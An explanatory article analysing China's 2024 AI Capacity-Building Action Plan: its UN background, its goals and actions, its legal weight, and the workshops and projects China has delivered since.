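# China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All

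## Where the plan came from

The AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All ("the Plan") is a Chinese government offer to help developing countries acquire, use and govern artificial intelligence. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced it on 25 September 2024 at a meeting that China and Zambia co-hosted at UN headquarters in New York. The Plan consists of five goals and ten actions by China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates the text 27 September 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, a list of its AI documents. The list also includes the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, a broader text with a similar name. China released a progress report on the Plan in October 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

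AI capacity-building means helping a country gain the infrastructure, skills, data and institutions it needs to develop, use and govern AI. Examples include a data centre, a course for civil servants, local-language text for training a model, and a regulator with enough staff to test a system before a hospital buys it. The AI divide is the gap between countries that can build and use AI and those that cannot.

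Part of that gap is the older digital divide. CGTN's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025) cites an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that 2.6 billion people, about a third of the world's population, had no internet access in 2024. The rest concerns who owns the technology. In *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*, UN Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed said a handful of powerful companies and "even fewer countries" had AI capacity.

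### From the Initiative to the announcement

The earliest document behind the Plan is the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. It mostly covers how states and developers should behave, and mentions help for poorer countries only in its last paragraph.

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among the co-sponsors. China's own resolution followed that summer. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, presented the two as complementary, with the American text "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity-building. Fu said China introduced its resolution because the technological gap between North and South was widening and because it wanted to emphasize the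 UN's central place in governing AI.

The result was resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July. China had submitted the draft on 25 June with 27 other states, including Zambia but no Western country. By the time of adoption, the resolution had 143 co-sponsors, according to *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024). *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* (Zhang, 2024) lists the United States among them.

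In early September, the Chinese government and the UN Secretariat held the first Workshop on AI Capacity-Building in Shanghai, a course for foreign officials that Wang said drew participants from nearly 40 countries. Later that month, days before the New York meeting, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the wider Pact for the Future. Mohammed said the Compact contained the first truly universal agreement on international AI governance. In it, governments committed to setting up an independent scientific panel on AI and backed networks and partnerships to build AI capacity in developing countries.

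### What resolution 78/311 asks of states

Eleven of the resolution's fifteen operative paragraphs open with "Encourages" or "Calls upon", which UN drafters use to make requests. States break no rule by ignoring these requests, and ABC News described both the American and the Chinese resolutions as non-binding.

The fifth paragraph is the closest to the later Plan. It encourages member states, especially developed countries and those developing countries "in a position to do so", to do more capacity-building. The suggested means include personnel training, policy exchanges, technical assistance, joint research laboratories and capacity-building centres. They also include technology transfer, but "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can refuse. Elsewhere the Assembly encourages more financing without naming a sum or creating a fund, and asks states to take account of many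 languages in the data they use to train large language models. The whole text covers only the non-military domain.

In one paragraph of the resolution, which the United States supported, the Assembly called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day the Assembly adopted the resolution, Fu used that language to criticize a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier, which would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing.

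The resolution gave a definite task only to the UN Secretary-General, who was to report, "within existing resources", on the difficulties developing countries face at the Assembly's session after next. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI diplomacy relies on soft law, meaning commitments without legal force, and that states keep the decisive say from agenda-setting through to implementation. The Plan fits that description. It is one government's voluntary response to a non-binding request, and the resolution provides no way to check whether China follows through.

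### What the Plan takes from the Initiative

Chinese officials and state media present the Initiative, the resolution and the Plan as a single line of policy. Li (2024) wrote in *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* that the resolution embodies the Initiative's "core principles". Yet neither the resolution nor the Plan mentions the Initiative by name. The Plan cites the resolution and the UN's 2030 development agenda as its basis. Wang tied the Plan to the Initiative by invoking Xi's Initiative in the speech that launched the Plan.

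The wording of the two documents is a better test of the link than the speeches are. China submitted the full texts of both to a UN commission on science and technology in its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), and their wording compares as follows.

| Subject | Initiative, October 2023 | Plan, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Suppliers of AI should respect other states' sovereignty and obey their laws; no use of AI to interfere in internal affairs | "Sovereign equality", as one item in a list of principles |
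| Role of the UN | Discussions within the UN on a new international institution to govern AI | UN coordination of development cooperation; risk assessment and standards under the UN; no new institution |
| Developing countries' voice | More "representation and voice"; equal rights, opportunities and rules | Standards and governance that take their interests into account |
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Controllability", in the title of the fifth goal |
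| Technology barriers | Opposition to exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | Not covered |
| Military AI | A "prudent and responsible attitude", especially from major countries | Not covered |
| Practical help | One sentence on cooperation and assistance | Most of the text |

The four principles that China stresses most (sovereignty, the UN, a voice for developing countries, human control) carry over into the Plan, but in less detail. Sovereignty goes from a full paragraph to two words. The Plan drops the complaints about technology barriers, although Wang made them in his speech. This may have been deliberate, since an offer of help is easier to accept without complaints, but no Chinese official has said so. The Plan also leaves out military AI, because resolution 78/311 excludes the subject.

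The Plan adds steps for China itself to take. The Initiative is almost entirely about what "we" or "all countries" should do, whereas the second half of the Plan lists things China is "ready to" do or, in a few cases, "will" do. The Plan names fields of work such as farming, health care and climate, and makes one promise with both a number and a deadline, to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025.

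The Assembly's resolution refers repeatedly to human rights, including in the paragraph that encourages states to build AI into their national development plans. The Plan does not use the phrase, and its nearest equivalents are personal privacy, non-discrimination and the digital rights of women and children.

### The meeting of 25 September 2024

The High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence took place during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. UN Web TV's recording, posted under the same name, lasts an hour and three quarters. The most prominent guests were Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, and Indonesia's coordinating minister, Luhut Binsar Pandjaitan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation* (2024) gives the attendance as high-level representatives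 from more than 80 "countries and international organizations". That figure includes organizations, so the number of governments in the room was somewhat lower.

Wang set out three principles before turning to the Plan. The first was a "comprehensive and balanced" approach, which treats capacity-building as part of AI governance, alongside ethics, safety and standards. The second was fairness: countries should not "erect walls, decouple or discriminate", and AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony or seeking unfair advantages". He named no country, but most listeners would have understood that he meant the United States, given what Fu had said in July about American investment rules.

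His third principle was multilateralism, by which he meant an AI governance mechanism inside the UN with every country taking part. This mattered in practice because much of the diplomacy on AI was then happening at summits where the host chose the guests. The newsletter Geopolitechs noted that Britain had invited China to its Bletchley summit, but that it was unclear whether the United States had invited it to a meeting planned for San Francisco that November.

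In her prepared remarks, Mohammed thanked China and Zambia for organising the meeting but mentioned neither resolution 78/311 nor the Plan. She referred instead to the Global Digital Compact and a report that the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI had issued the week before. She picked out three of the report's proposals: a network linking AI centres across countries, a global fund on AI for development, and a shared framework for data. Unlike Wang, she also raised the gap between men and women in AI, observing that the leaders of the dominant companies were all men. The first proposal has since led to a UN-promoted network of AI capacity-building centres. The network began work in July 2026 with a centre at Shanghai's Fudan University as a founding member, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026).

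Zambia sent Felix Mutati, its minister of technology and science. Neither China's account of the meeting nor the UN's page on the recording reports what he said there. At another event in New York that week, he asked private investors to put money into Zambian technology and, because the country was short of electricity, into power generation and transmission (Efficacy News, 2024).

The Chinese, Zambian and UN accounts of the meeting don't explain why Zambia was co-host. Zambia was among the original sponsors of the resolution, and its UN ambassador, Chola Milambo, had led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact with Sweden's ambassador. *Global Digital Compact Co-facilitators visited China in April 2024*, from Zambia's Mission to the UN, records that the two ambassadors held talks in Beijing that spring on AI governance, among other things. Zambia's foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe,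 said his country was using its role in the negotiations to get the needs of the Global South represented, according to tioz.news' *Zambia Champions Digital Inclusion at UN Global Digital Compact Talks*. An African state already helping to lead the UN's main digital negotiation would have been an obvious partner for China, though this explanation is an inference.

### The Group of Friends

In the same speech, Wang proposed a "group of friends" to help carry out the resolution and the Plan. This is the usual name at the UN for an informal group of member states with a shared interest in a topic. Such a group is not based on a treaty and cannot bind its participants, spend UN money or instruct UN staff. It can keep a subject on diplomats' agendas, gather opinions, draft wording for the next resolution, and arrange courses and visits.

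The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building first met on 3 December 2024, with China and Zambia as chairs. Zhang reported that representatives from more than 80 other countries attended, including the United States, Britain, France and Russia.

The Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 five months before the Group of Friends existed, though some accounts credit the Group with producing it. UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* describes that meeting as follow-up to the resolution, the Compact and the Plan. The mix-up may come from the similar phrase "core group", which refers to the states that worked on the draft. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2025) said that China had tabled the resolution "together with the core group", and placed the Plan and the Group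 of Friends after the resolution.

In April 2025 the two chairs sent UN members and international organizations a questionnaire asking what they wanted from the Group. More than 70 countries attended a side event on 6 May 2025, by CGTN's count. A further meeting on 5 May 2026 drew over 120 people from more than 50 countries and international organizations, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). By then the Group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China and was about to run a regional workshop in Zhejiang with the UN's economic and social affairs department, according to *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026).

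Fu also said that the Group had "grown from strength to strength". Reported turnout, however, fell from more than 80 countries to more than 70, and then to over 50 including organizations. These figures don't support the claim of growth, but they are only weak evidence of decline, because founding meetings tend to attract more participants and the counts are loose, come from Chinese sources, and measure attendance rather than membership.

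Zambia has used the Group to press for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, which Milambo called for around the May 2026 meeting (Zambia's Mission to the UN, 2026). The Group has no budget for this, so the money would have to come from participating governments and companies.

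## What the plan promises, action by action

The English version of the Plan, which China's foreign ministry published as *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), is roughly 900 words long. It opens with a preamble, followed by the goals and actions. The English version lists the actions with dashes, while the Chinese version numbers them from one to ten. The Government of China later submitted both versions to a UN commission.

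Neither version sorts the actions under the goals, but Wang sorted most of them in his launch speech. He put one action under infrastructure, two under AI Plus, three under literacy and training, two under data and one under safety. He left out the action on climate and biodiversity, which fits best under AI Plus because that goal covers both subjects.

### The five goals

The first goal is to connect AI and digital infrastructure across countries, so that the Global South can "truly access AI". The second is to apply AI across industry, farming, health, education and other sectors, which China calls AI Plus. The third is to train specialists and teach the public about AI, and it includes the "digital and AI rights" of women and children. The fourth covers the lawful movement of data across borders, personal privacy, and training data diverse enough to reduce bias. The fifth is safe, reliable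 and controllable AI, with frameworks for assessing risk and technical standards developed under the UN.

The Plan includes no measure for any of these goals. It sets no target for how many people or countries should gain access to AI, to what kind of AI, or by when. The Plan therefore has to be judged by the actions it lists.

### The ten actions

| Goal | Action | Who acts | Verb | Number or deadline |
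|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1. Develop AI infrastructure and build joint laboratories; carry out the results of the UN's Summit of the Future | China | "is ready to" | None |
| AI Plus | 2. Cooperate on AI models, on uses such as health care and farming, and on industry and supply chains | China | "is ready to" | None |
| AI Plus | 3. Use AI for green development, climate change and biodiversity | China | "is ready to" | None |
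| AI Plus | 4. Set up an international cooperation platform; hold industry exchanges; build open-source communities | China; Chinese AI industries and alliances | "is ready to" | None |
| Literacy and training | 5. Hold short and medium-term courses; share teaching resources; run joint education and exchange programmes | Chinese government | "will" | None |
| Literacy and training | 6. Strengthen help with human resources; hold workshops and seminars | Chinese government | "is ready to" for the help; "will" for the workshops and seminars | 10 by the end of 2025 |
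| Literacy and training | 7. Spread knowledge of AI among the public, online and offline | China | "is ready to" | None |
| Data | 8. Develop language or data resources; counter discrimination; protect linguistic and cultural diversity | China | "is ready to" | None |
| Data | 9. Improve data infrastructure; promote fair use of global data | China | "is ready to" | None |
| Safety | 10. Align AI strategies; share policies and practices in testing, certification and regulation | China | "is ready to" | None |

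No action comes with a sum of money or names a partner country.

For eight of the ten actions, China says only that it "is ready to" take them. The Chinese text makes the same distinction, using *yuan* ("willing to") for those eight and *jiang* ("will") for the courses and workshops. Holding only six workshops by the end of 2025 would therefore have broken a promise, whereas never building a joint laboratory would not. Wang blurred the distinction somewhat in his speech by announcing that China "will take 10 major actions", though he then used "is ready to" for everything except training.

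The promise of ten workshops and seminars is firmer than the rest, but it still leaves China a lot of discretion. In the Chinese text, the government promises ten more after the Shanghai Workshop of September 2024, so that workshop doesn't count towards the total. The Chinese text describes the ten events broadly, roughly as "training and seminar programmes in the field of AI", so government courses outside the numbered Workshop on AI Capacity-Building series could also count. The Plan sets no minimum length, class size or syllabus. The only other commitment worded with "will", for short and medium-term courses, has no number, so two or three courses would satisfy it.

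The training actions are also the only ones the Plan assigns to "the Chinese government". For the others it uses "China", or in Chinese *Zhongfang* ("the Chinese side"), a looser term that could include universities and companies. In the fourth action, China also declares its AI industry ready for exchanges abroad, but names no company.

The sixth action, which includes the ten workshops, is the only one that China describes as assistance. The others are mostly about cooperation, which could mean a grant, a loan, or a contract under which a partner government pays a Chinese company. The Plan does not specify, for example, whether a data centre under the first action would be a gift or would leave the recipient in debt. The second action includes cooperation on supply chains, which would help Chinese exporters as well as their customers.

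The Plan also offers joint laboratories and an international cooperation platform, which are concrete enough that someone could check whether they exist. But it doesn't say how many laboratories there will be, so a single one would fulfil the offer, and it doesn't specify whether the platform is a website, a training centre or a new organization.

### Where the goals go further than the actions

The actions on training add the ten workshops and seminars to the goal, but those on data and safety cover less than the goals do.

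The data goal includes the "orderly and free" movement of data across borders and exploring a global platform for sharing it. Neither appears in the two data actions, and privacy doesn't either. In those actions, China offers to help develop language or data resources and to improve data infrastructure. The Chinese text specifies that the first offer concerns corpora, the collections of text that developers use to train language models. A corpus in Bemba, for instance, could help developers build models that work better for Zambians who speak it, but a country can build one without any global exchange of data.

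The language on diversity and bias in this part of the Plan closely follows UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, which encouraged states to "promote, protect and preserve linguistic and cultural diversity". The Plan extends the idea from language models to AI data in general.

The gap between goal and action is wider on safety. Under the goal, countries would conduct "joint risk assessment" of AI research and applications, and support global frameworks and standards under the UN. In the matching action, China offers to share its policies and its technical practices in testing, evaluation, certification and regulation, and to "jointly address" risks. Sharing a testing practice can be as simple as handing over a manual or giving a lecture, while joint assessment would require Chinese and foreign experts to examine the same system and compare their conclusions. The Chinese wording of the goal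 is milder than the English, closer to "jointly study and judge" the risks.

China came closer to the safety goal in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which encourages leading AI countries to build platforms for recognizing each other's safety assessments. The plan doesn't commit China to building one, though.

The tenth action also covers "synergizing" AI strategies, a common term in Chinese diplomacy for coordinating a partner's national plans with China's. This could be among the Plan's more consequential offers for a government that has yet to write an AI strategy, since advice at that stage may shape later choices about rules and suppliers. The Plan doesn't specify what the coordination would involve.

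### Zeng Yi's reading

The most detailed early commentary on the Plan came from Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and was then a member of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. He is sympathetic to the Plan and presents it as a consensus between the Chinese government and the country's AI researchers and companies.

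In the version on the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* page, Zeng treats infrastructure as the foundation because many low- and middle-income countries lack the hardware and software that everything else depends on. He also calls safety and governance vital, and training crucial if capacity-building is to last. He compares training to teaching people to fish rather than giving them fish, and argues that every country has the sovereignty to train its own people to develop original AI. He values public literacy because citizens who understand what AI can currently do can make better collective decisions about it. He favours open-source communities as the most transparent and direct way for advanced countries to help others.

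Zeng's account of what capacity-building needs is coherent, but it doesn't match the strength of the plan's promises. Zeng treats infrastructure as the foundation, yet the promise on infrastructure is worded as "ready to" and includes no number. The only promise with a number is for workshops and seminars, which cost much less than data centres. Zeng also reads more into the text in places. He says training data "must come from local sources", whereas China offers only to work with other countries on language or data resources.

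A second version of the essay, Global Times' *China's Capacity Building Action Plan provides strong support to UN's AI vision* (2024), wrongly calls the Plan the first document on AI capacity-building "passed by consensus". The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 without a vote, but it never adopted the Plan.

### What is missing

The Plan has no budget. It mentions investment only in the preamble, where China calls on "all parties" to put more into AI capacity-building. It also has no reporting requirement, so the progress report that China released in October 2026 was voluntary. The Plan does not specify how a country should apply, which Chinese ministry would handle the request, or how China would choose between applicants.

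The Plan also never mentions chips or computing power, the processors and data centres needed to train and run AI models. The phrase "AI infrastructure" in the first action may cover them, but the Plan doesn't define it. China may have left them out because American export controls were already restricting its own supply of advanced chips, which would have made a promise to share them awkward. This is a guess, and commercial or drafting reasons could explain the omission just as well.

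Later Chinese documents do cover computing power. The Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for faster construction of computing power, data centres and clean electricity. In July 2026 several Chinese government departments issued a plan for international AI cooperation that includes access to computing power as one of its eight areas, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Neither document amends the 2024 Plan, which still doesn't promise processors to other countries.

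### Legal standing

The Plan is a proposal by one state, though its UN document number, A/79/545, can make it look like more than that.

The number comes from the letter Fu sent with the Plan to the UN Secretary-General on 15 October 2024. Fu described the Plan as China's way of implementing resolution 78/311 and asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document. The UN did so on 23 October, under the agenda item on follow-up to major UN conferences.

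Any member state can make such a request. According to the United Nations' *Editorial Manual*, the Secretariat normally reproduces these letters and their attachments as submitted, apart from clearly unintentional mistakes and points of format. After the Soviet Union objected to the circulation of an Israeli letter, Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim set out the practice in the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 January 1973 from the Secretary-General* (1973). He wrote that the test was whether a letter related on its face to an item on the agenda, and that circulation "in no way implies a position by the Secretariat" on the content.

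China uses the procedure regularly. It set out its position on Taiwan in a letter of 30 September 2024 in the same document series, and it submitted the Global AI Governance Action Plan to the Assembly in a letter of 30 July 2025, under the same agenda item as the capacity-building plan.

Circulation has some value because the UN translates the Plan into its other official languages and gives it a permanent reference, so delegates can cite it and China can't quietly change the wording. But circulation doesn't make the Plan UN policy, give UN staff any work to do or oblige other governments to take part.

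A state can sometimes bind itself in law by a public promise, even without a treaty. In 1974, for example, France declared that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the International Court of Justice treated its declarations as binding. The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, drew on that case in its guiding principles for such promises. A foreign minister can make one, and Wang announced the Plan in public. But the declaration must show a will to be bound, and it creates obligations only if its terms are "clear and specific". Under the principles, it is read narrowly where there is doubt.

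Most of the Plan is too unclear to create a legal obligation. The promise of ten workshops and seminars comes closest, but nothing in the Plan or in Wang's speech suggests that China meant to take on a legal duty. Missing that target would have damaged China's reputation. China's call for more investment doesn't bind other states either, because under the same principles one state's declaration creates no obligation for others unless they clearly accept it.

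### The case for loose wording, and the case against

One reasonable argument for leaving the offers open is that developing countries' needs vary a great deal. Resolution 78/311 repeatedly calls for help that fits these countries' own needs, policies and priorities. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) divides them into types according to their gaps in AI capability, with Pacific and Caribbean island states as examples of one type. A small island state might want better storm warnings, while a larger country with many programmers might want a laboratory or access to models. If China had fixed the mix of projects in New York, it might have delivered what it had promised rather than what its partners needed. On this view, the Plan lists options, and China makes the real commitments later, in agreements with individual governments.

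Almost nothing in the 2024 Plan can be checked. *From innovation to deployment*, an article about the July 2025 plan, criticizes that document's promises of inclusivity because they "lack operational substance". The same objection applies to most of the 2024 Plan, though not to the ten workshops and seminars.

China's dealings with Africa suggest that it could have made the AI plan more specific without dictating projects to anyone. Less than three weeks before Wang's announcement, China and 53 African countries agreed the *Forum on China-Africa Cooperation Beijing Action Plan (2025-2027)* (2024). In it China promised 360 billion yuan of financial support over three years, divided into credit lines, assistance and company investment. It also promised 60,000 training places and support for Chinese businesses to undertake 20 digital projects. These totals left open which countries would receive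 what. The following June, Chinese and African officials met to review progress, and China published 35 outcomes, listed in CGTN's *Implementation outcomes of the FOCAC Beijing Summit follow-up actions* (2025). China chose which outcomes to list, so this was not an independent audit, but readers could at least compare them with the promised numbers.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Plan, because the African document came out of a summit with known partners, backed by a long-established forum, while the Plan was an open offer to any interested country. This difference helps explain why the Plan names no projects. It is a weaker excuse for the lack of an overall budget, and it does not excuse the lack of a reporting duty, since China could have promised an annual report without knowing what partners would ask for.

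China has since made firmer offers on AI outside the Plan. In July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Renmin University of China (2026) reported that he also promised to enable 30 countries to use a Chinese AI weather-warning system and to develop AI application centres with named partners, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. An outsider can count those places and countries, whereas nine of the Plan's ten actions promise nothing an outsider could count.

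## What China has delivered since September 2024

China promised to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, but only two of them are easy to identify. Both belong to the Workshop on AI Capacity-Building, a numbered series for foreign officials that began shortly before the Plan.

| Date | Host | Countries taking part | Within the promised period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2024 | Chinese government and UN Secretariat, Shanghai | Nearly 40 | No, before the Plan |
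| From 12 May 2025 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | Nearly 40, including regional organizations | Yes |
| From 20 October 2025 | East China Normal University, Shanghai | 21 | Yes |
| 7–12 September 2026 | Peking University, Beijing | 37 | No, after the deadline |

Ma (2025) gives the Tsinghua figure in his speech opening that Workshop, *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu At the Opening Ceremony*. Yao (2026) counts 38 participants for October 2025 in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) gives the Peking University figure.

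### Two workshops, or ten?

On a strict count, China held two of the ten. The ten do not include the first Workshop, and the Peking University one was held more than eight months late.

A looser count of named events reaches four, but only by including two doubtful ones. One is the first Workshop. The other was held on 23 October 2025 at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and *AI for all* (Bi, 2025) reported it as a separate workshop. But 23 October was the fourth day of East China Normal University's six-day programme, which included visits around the city, according to the Shanghai government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). Egyptian officials attended both the programme and the 23 October event. The event was probably a site visit by the same group, so counting it separately would count one course twice.

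China could still have reached ten through government courses outside the series, which the Plan's wording allows. The science ministry runs such courses and brought 21 people from 12 developing countries to Shanghai for one in April 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026). That course was too late to count, but the ministry may have held others in 2025, and so may the commerce ministry, which has long trained officials from developing countries. China would have needed eight such courses in fifteen months, which is plausible for a government that promised Africa alone 60,000 training places over three years.

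The two Workshops alone don't fulfil the promise of ten courses, and Chinese officials have been vague about the total. Ten weeks before the deadline, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had hosted the Workshop "several times", according to Xinhua's *China to deliver benefits of modernization to people worldwide* (2025). In October 2026 he said China had kept its word on the Plan and that its new Progress Report set out two years of results, experience and cases. He gave no number of courses in the remarks China News Service reported. An official list of the ten would settle the matter, and the Progress Report is the natural place for it.

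### How many people took part

By May 2026, China's three Workshops had brought together nearly 200 representatives, according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026). The article credits the Workshops to the Group of Friends, although the first took place three months before the Group existed.

The total fits the other figures reasonably well. If 38 people attended the third Workshop in October 2025, about 160 must have attended the first two, or about 80 each. With nearly 40 countries at each, that is about two people per country. The third Workshop would then have been about half the size of the earlier ones. The number of countries rose back to 37 at Peking University, so October 2025 may just have been a small session.

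Probably slightly fewer than 200 different people attended, since some may have come more than once. Ahmed Saleh, an Egyptian foreign ministry official who attended in October 2025, told the Shanghai government about an earlier visit that May, the month of the Tsinghua workshop. "This is not just talk," said Saleh, who was impressed that China had held three workshops within sixteen months of the UN resolution.

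China also plans regional workshops in Africa and the Asia-Pacific with the UN's economic and social affairs department. These could reach officials who can't spend a week in China.

### What the courses taught

The Workshops are short introductions to AI policy and the Chinese AI industry. At Tsinghua, participants heard from Chinese experts on AI development and governance, and visited companies to see AI used in education, travel and health care. The October 2025 programme covered inclusive development, global governance, ethics, industrial uses and education, and included visits to robotics centres, universities and medical institutions.

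The organizers of the science ministry's two-week course in April 2026 published a fuller programme. Eighteen lecturers took part. One explained how sensors and AI guide decisions in steel production, and another explained how poorer countries could build health services around AI and robotics. Staff from OPPO, ByteDance and MiniMax discussed smartphone business models, internet applications and market trends. An associate dean of Fudan's School of Marxism spoke about recent advances in AI and how they relate to China's model of governance. Participants also visited the payments company Ant Group. At least five of the lecturers worked for companies, so the course was partly a showcase for Chinese suppliers, though officials who buy AI systems would learn something useful from meeting the suppliers.

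The published programme included no sessions in which participants built or tested a model. A week or two of lectures can help civil servants ask vendors better questions, but it can't produce the engineers and auditors a country needs to run its own systems.

The accounts of these courses cover attendance and praise from participants, but no tests of what people learned and no later checks on whether their ministries did anything differently. China's stated aim goes beyond attendance. At the Peking University opening, assistant foreign minister Liu Bin said the emphasis should be on helping developing countries acquire the "underlying capabilities" to develop AI themselves, according to Global Times.

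### The promise of 5,000 places

Xi Jinping made a much larger promise of 5,000 training places over five years at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026).

That averages 1,000 places a year, or about 26 courses the size of October 2025's, one every two weeks. It is also five times as many people each year as the first three Workshops reached in total. Workshops hosted by one university at a time won't be enough, so most of the places will presumably be in larger classes or on courses run by ministries.

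The offer is more modest for the countries receiving the help. Shared equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, it comes to seven or eight places per country per year. That could make a difference to Lesotho's civil service but hardly any to Indonesia's. Xi didn't specify how long the courses would be, so a place on a two-day seminar would count the same as one on a three-month technical course. Still, anyone can check in 2031 whether China provided 5,000 places if it publishes attendance for each course and doesn't count the same course under several programmes.

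### Projects in partner countries

The Plan sets no target for most of the other actions, so an outsider can at most check whether China has done something that fits the description. It has done so in several countries. Yao lists many projects, but he writes from a sympathetic point of view, as he directs the day-to-day work of a Fudan centre on AI governance and lectured on the science ministry's course. He presents the projects as progress since the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, rather than since the 2024 Plan.

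Projects in **Laos** are among the closest matches to the Plan, and together they relate to its actions on infrastructure, models, training and language data. The China-Laos AI Innovation Cooperation Center works on computing infrastructure, training and a language model for Lao, which has few speakers and little online text compared with English or Chinese. Laos released the model, LaoAI, in September 2025. Developers also have LaoBench, a dataset for testing how well models handle Lao. Yao connects the wider work to a joint statement by the Chinese and Lao governments, but does not report who paid for the model or how many people use it.

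The **Mazu weather-warning system** is the clearest case of help from a Chinese public body. The China Meteorological Administration developed it to warn of several kinds of hazard, and it fits the Plan's action on climate. Yao writes that by April 2026 the system was deployed in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, and that more than 40 countries were using cloud-based versions. In July China handed over a second version to Djibouti, and the Xinhua commentary on that month's conference presented the handover as a promise kept.

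Xi promised at the conference to help 30 countries use Mazu. If use through the cloud counts, China had already passed that number before he spoke. But the Chinese wording suggests putting the system into operation in each country. In that case, seven is the better baseline, and China has more than 20 countries to go. The figures also don't measure what matters most, whether warnings reach people in time for them to act.

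In **Brazil**, China Agricultural University and Brazil's National Institute of the Semi-Arid Region set up a joint laboratory on machinery and AI for family farms, the kind of laboratory the Plan offers. On a farm outside Brasília, Chinese and Brazilian partners run an irrigation system that lets a professor watch soil moisture on a screen and open valves several kilometres away, according to a July 2026 China News Service report. That project appears in a collection of ten cases from China's planning commission, the third such collection in three years. The commission also signed a memorandum with Brazilian agencies in July 2025 for an AI application centre, according to Lingua Sinica, a site that tracks Chinese influence abroad. Those accounts don't mention the Plan as the basis for any of the three projects.

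China has delivered the least on safety. The closest item to joint risk assessment on Yao's list is only an agreement between China and Southeast Asian ministers to promote an AI safety network, which would cover safety assessment, deepfake detection and emergency response.

### What counts as delivery

Companies, not ministries, are behind many of the most widely used projects, and this makes it hard to credit them to the Plan.

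A Ugandan team developed Sunflower, a language model that covers 31 Ugandan languages, from Qwen 3, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models as open weights, meaning that anyone can download and adapt them, so the team didn't have to train a large model from scratch. But the team adapted the model to local languages itself, and Alibaba had been releasing open Qwen models since 2023, a year before the Plan. The American company Airbnb also runs its customer service on Qwen, according to Xinhua's July 2026 survey of Chinese AI cooperation. Counting every use of a Chinese open model as delivery would therefore include uses that have nothing to do with helping the Global South.

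Open models still matter. By February 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and had made over 200,000 modified versions. A free model may well be more useful to a developer in Kampala than a week of lectures in Beijing. The Plan promises to build open-source communities, and the Chinese government could reasonably claim some credit for encouraging companies to share their work. But no one has shown that Alibaba would have released less without the Plan.

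Corporate training raises a similar problem. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people, a hundred times the number that attended the first three Workshops. It also signed a memorandum with Cambodia's education ministry on school equipment and digital skills. Huawei also sells cloud systems, and a Cambodian provider already uses one to serve government departments and banks. Such training can help students and also win Huawei customers. It doesn't count towards the ten workshops, which the Plan assigns to "the Chinese government".

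Some of Yao's other examples have even less to do with aid. Tencent plans to invest more than $150 million in cloud infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, a rich country and a promising market. State Grid, China's state-owned power company, introduced an AI model in Brazil to inspect power lines on a network that its own subsidiary operates.

Help can reasonably be counted as part of the Plan if a Chinese public body provided it after September 2024 under a document that cites the Plan. The two 2025 workshops meet this test. *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, explicitly calls the October workshop a step in carrying out the Plan. Mazu comes from a public body, but the evidence linking it to the Plan is that officials and state media mention the two together. LaoAI has government backing, but under a separate bilateral arrangement.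 Sunflower and Huawei's courses do not meet the test.

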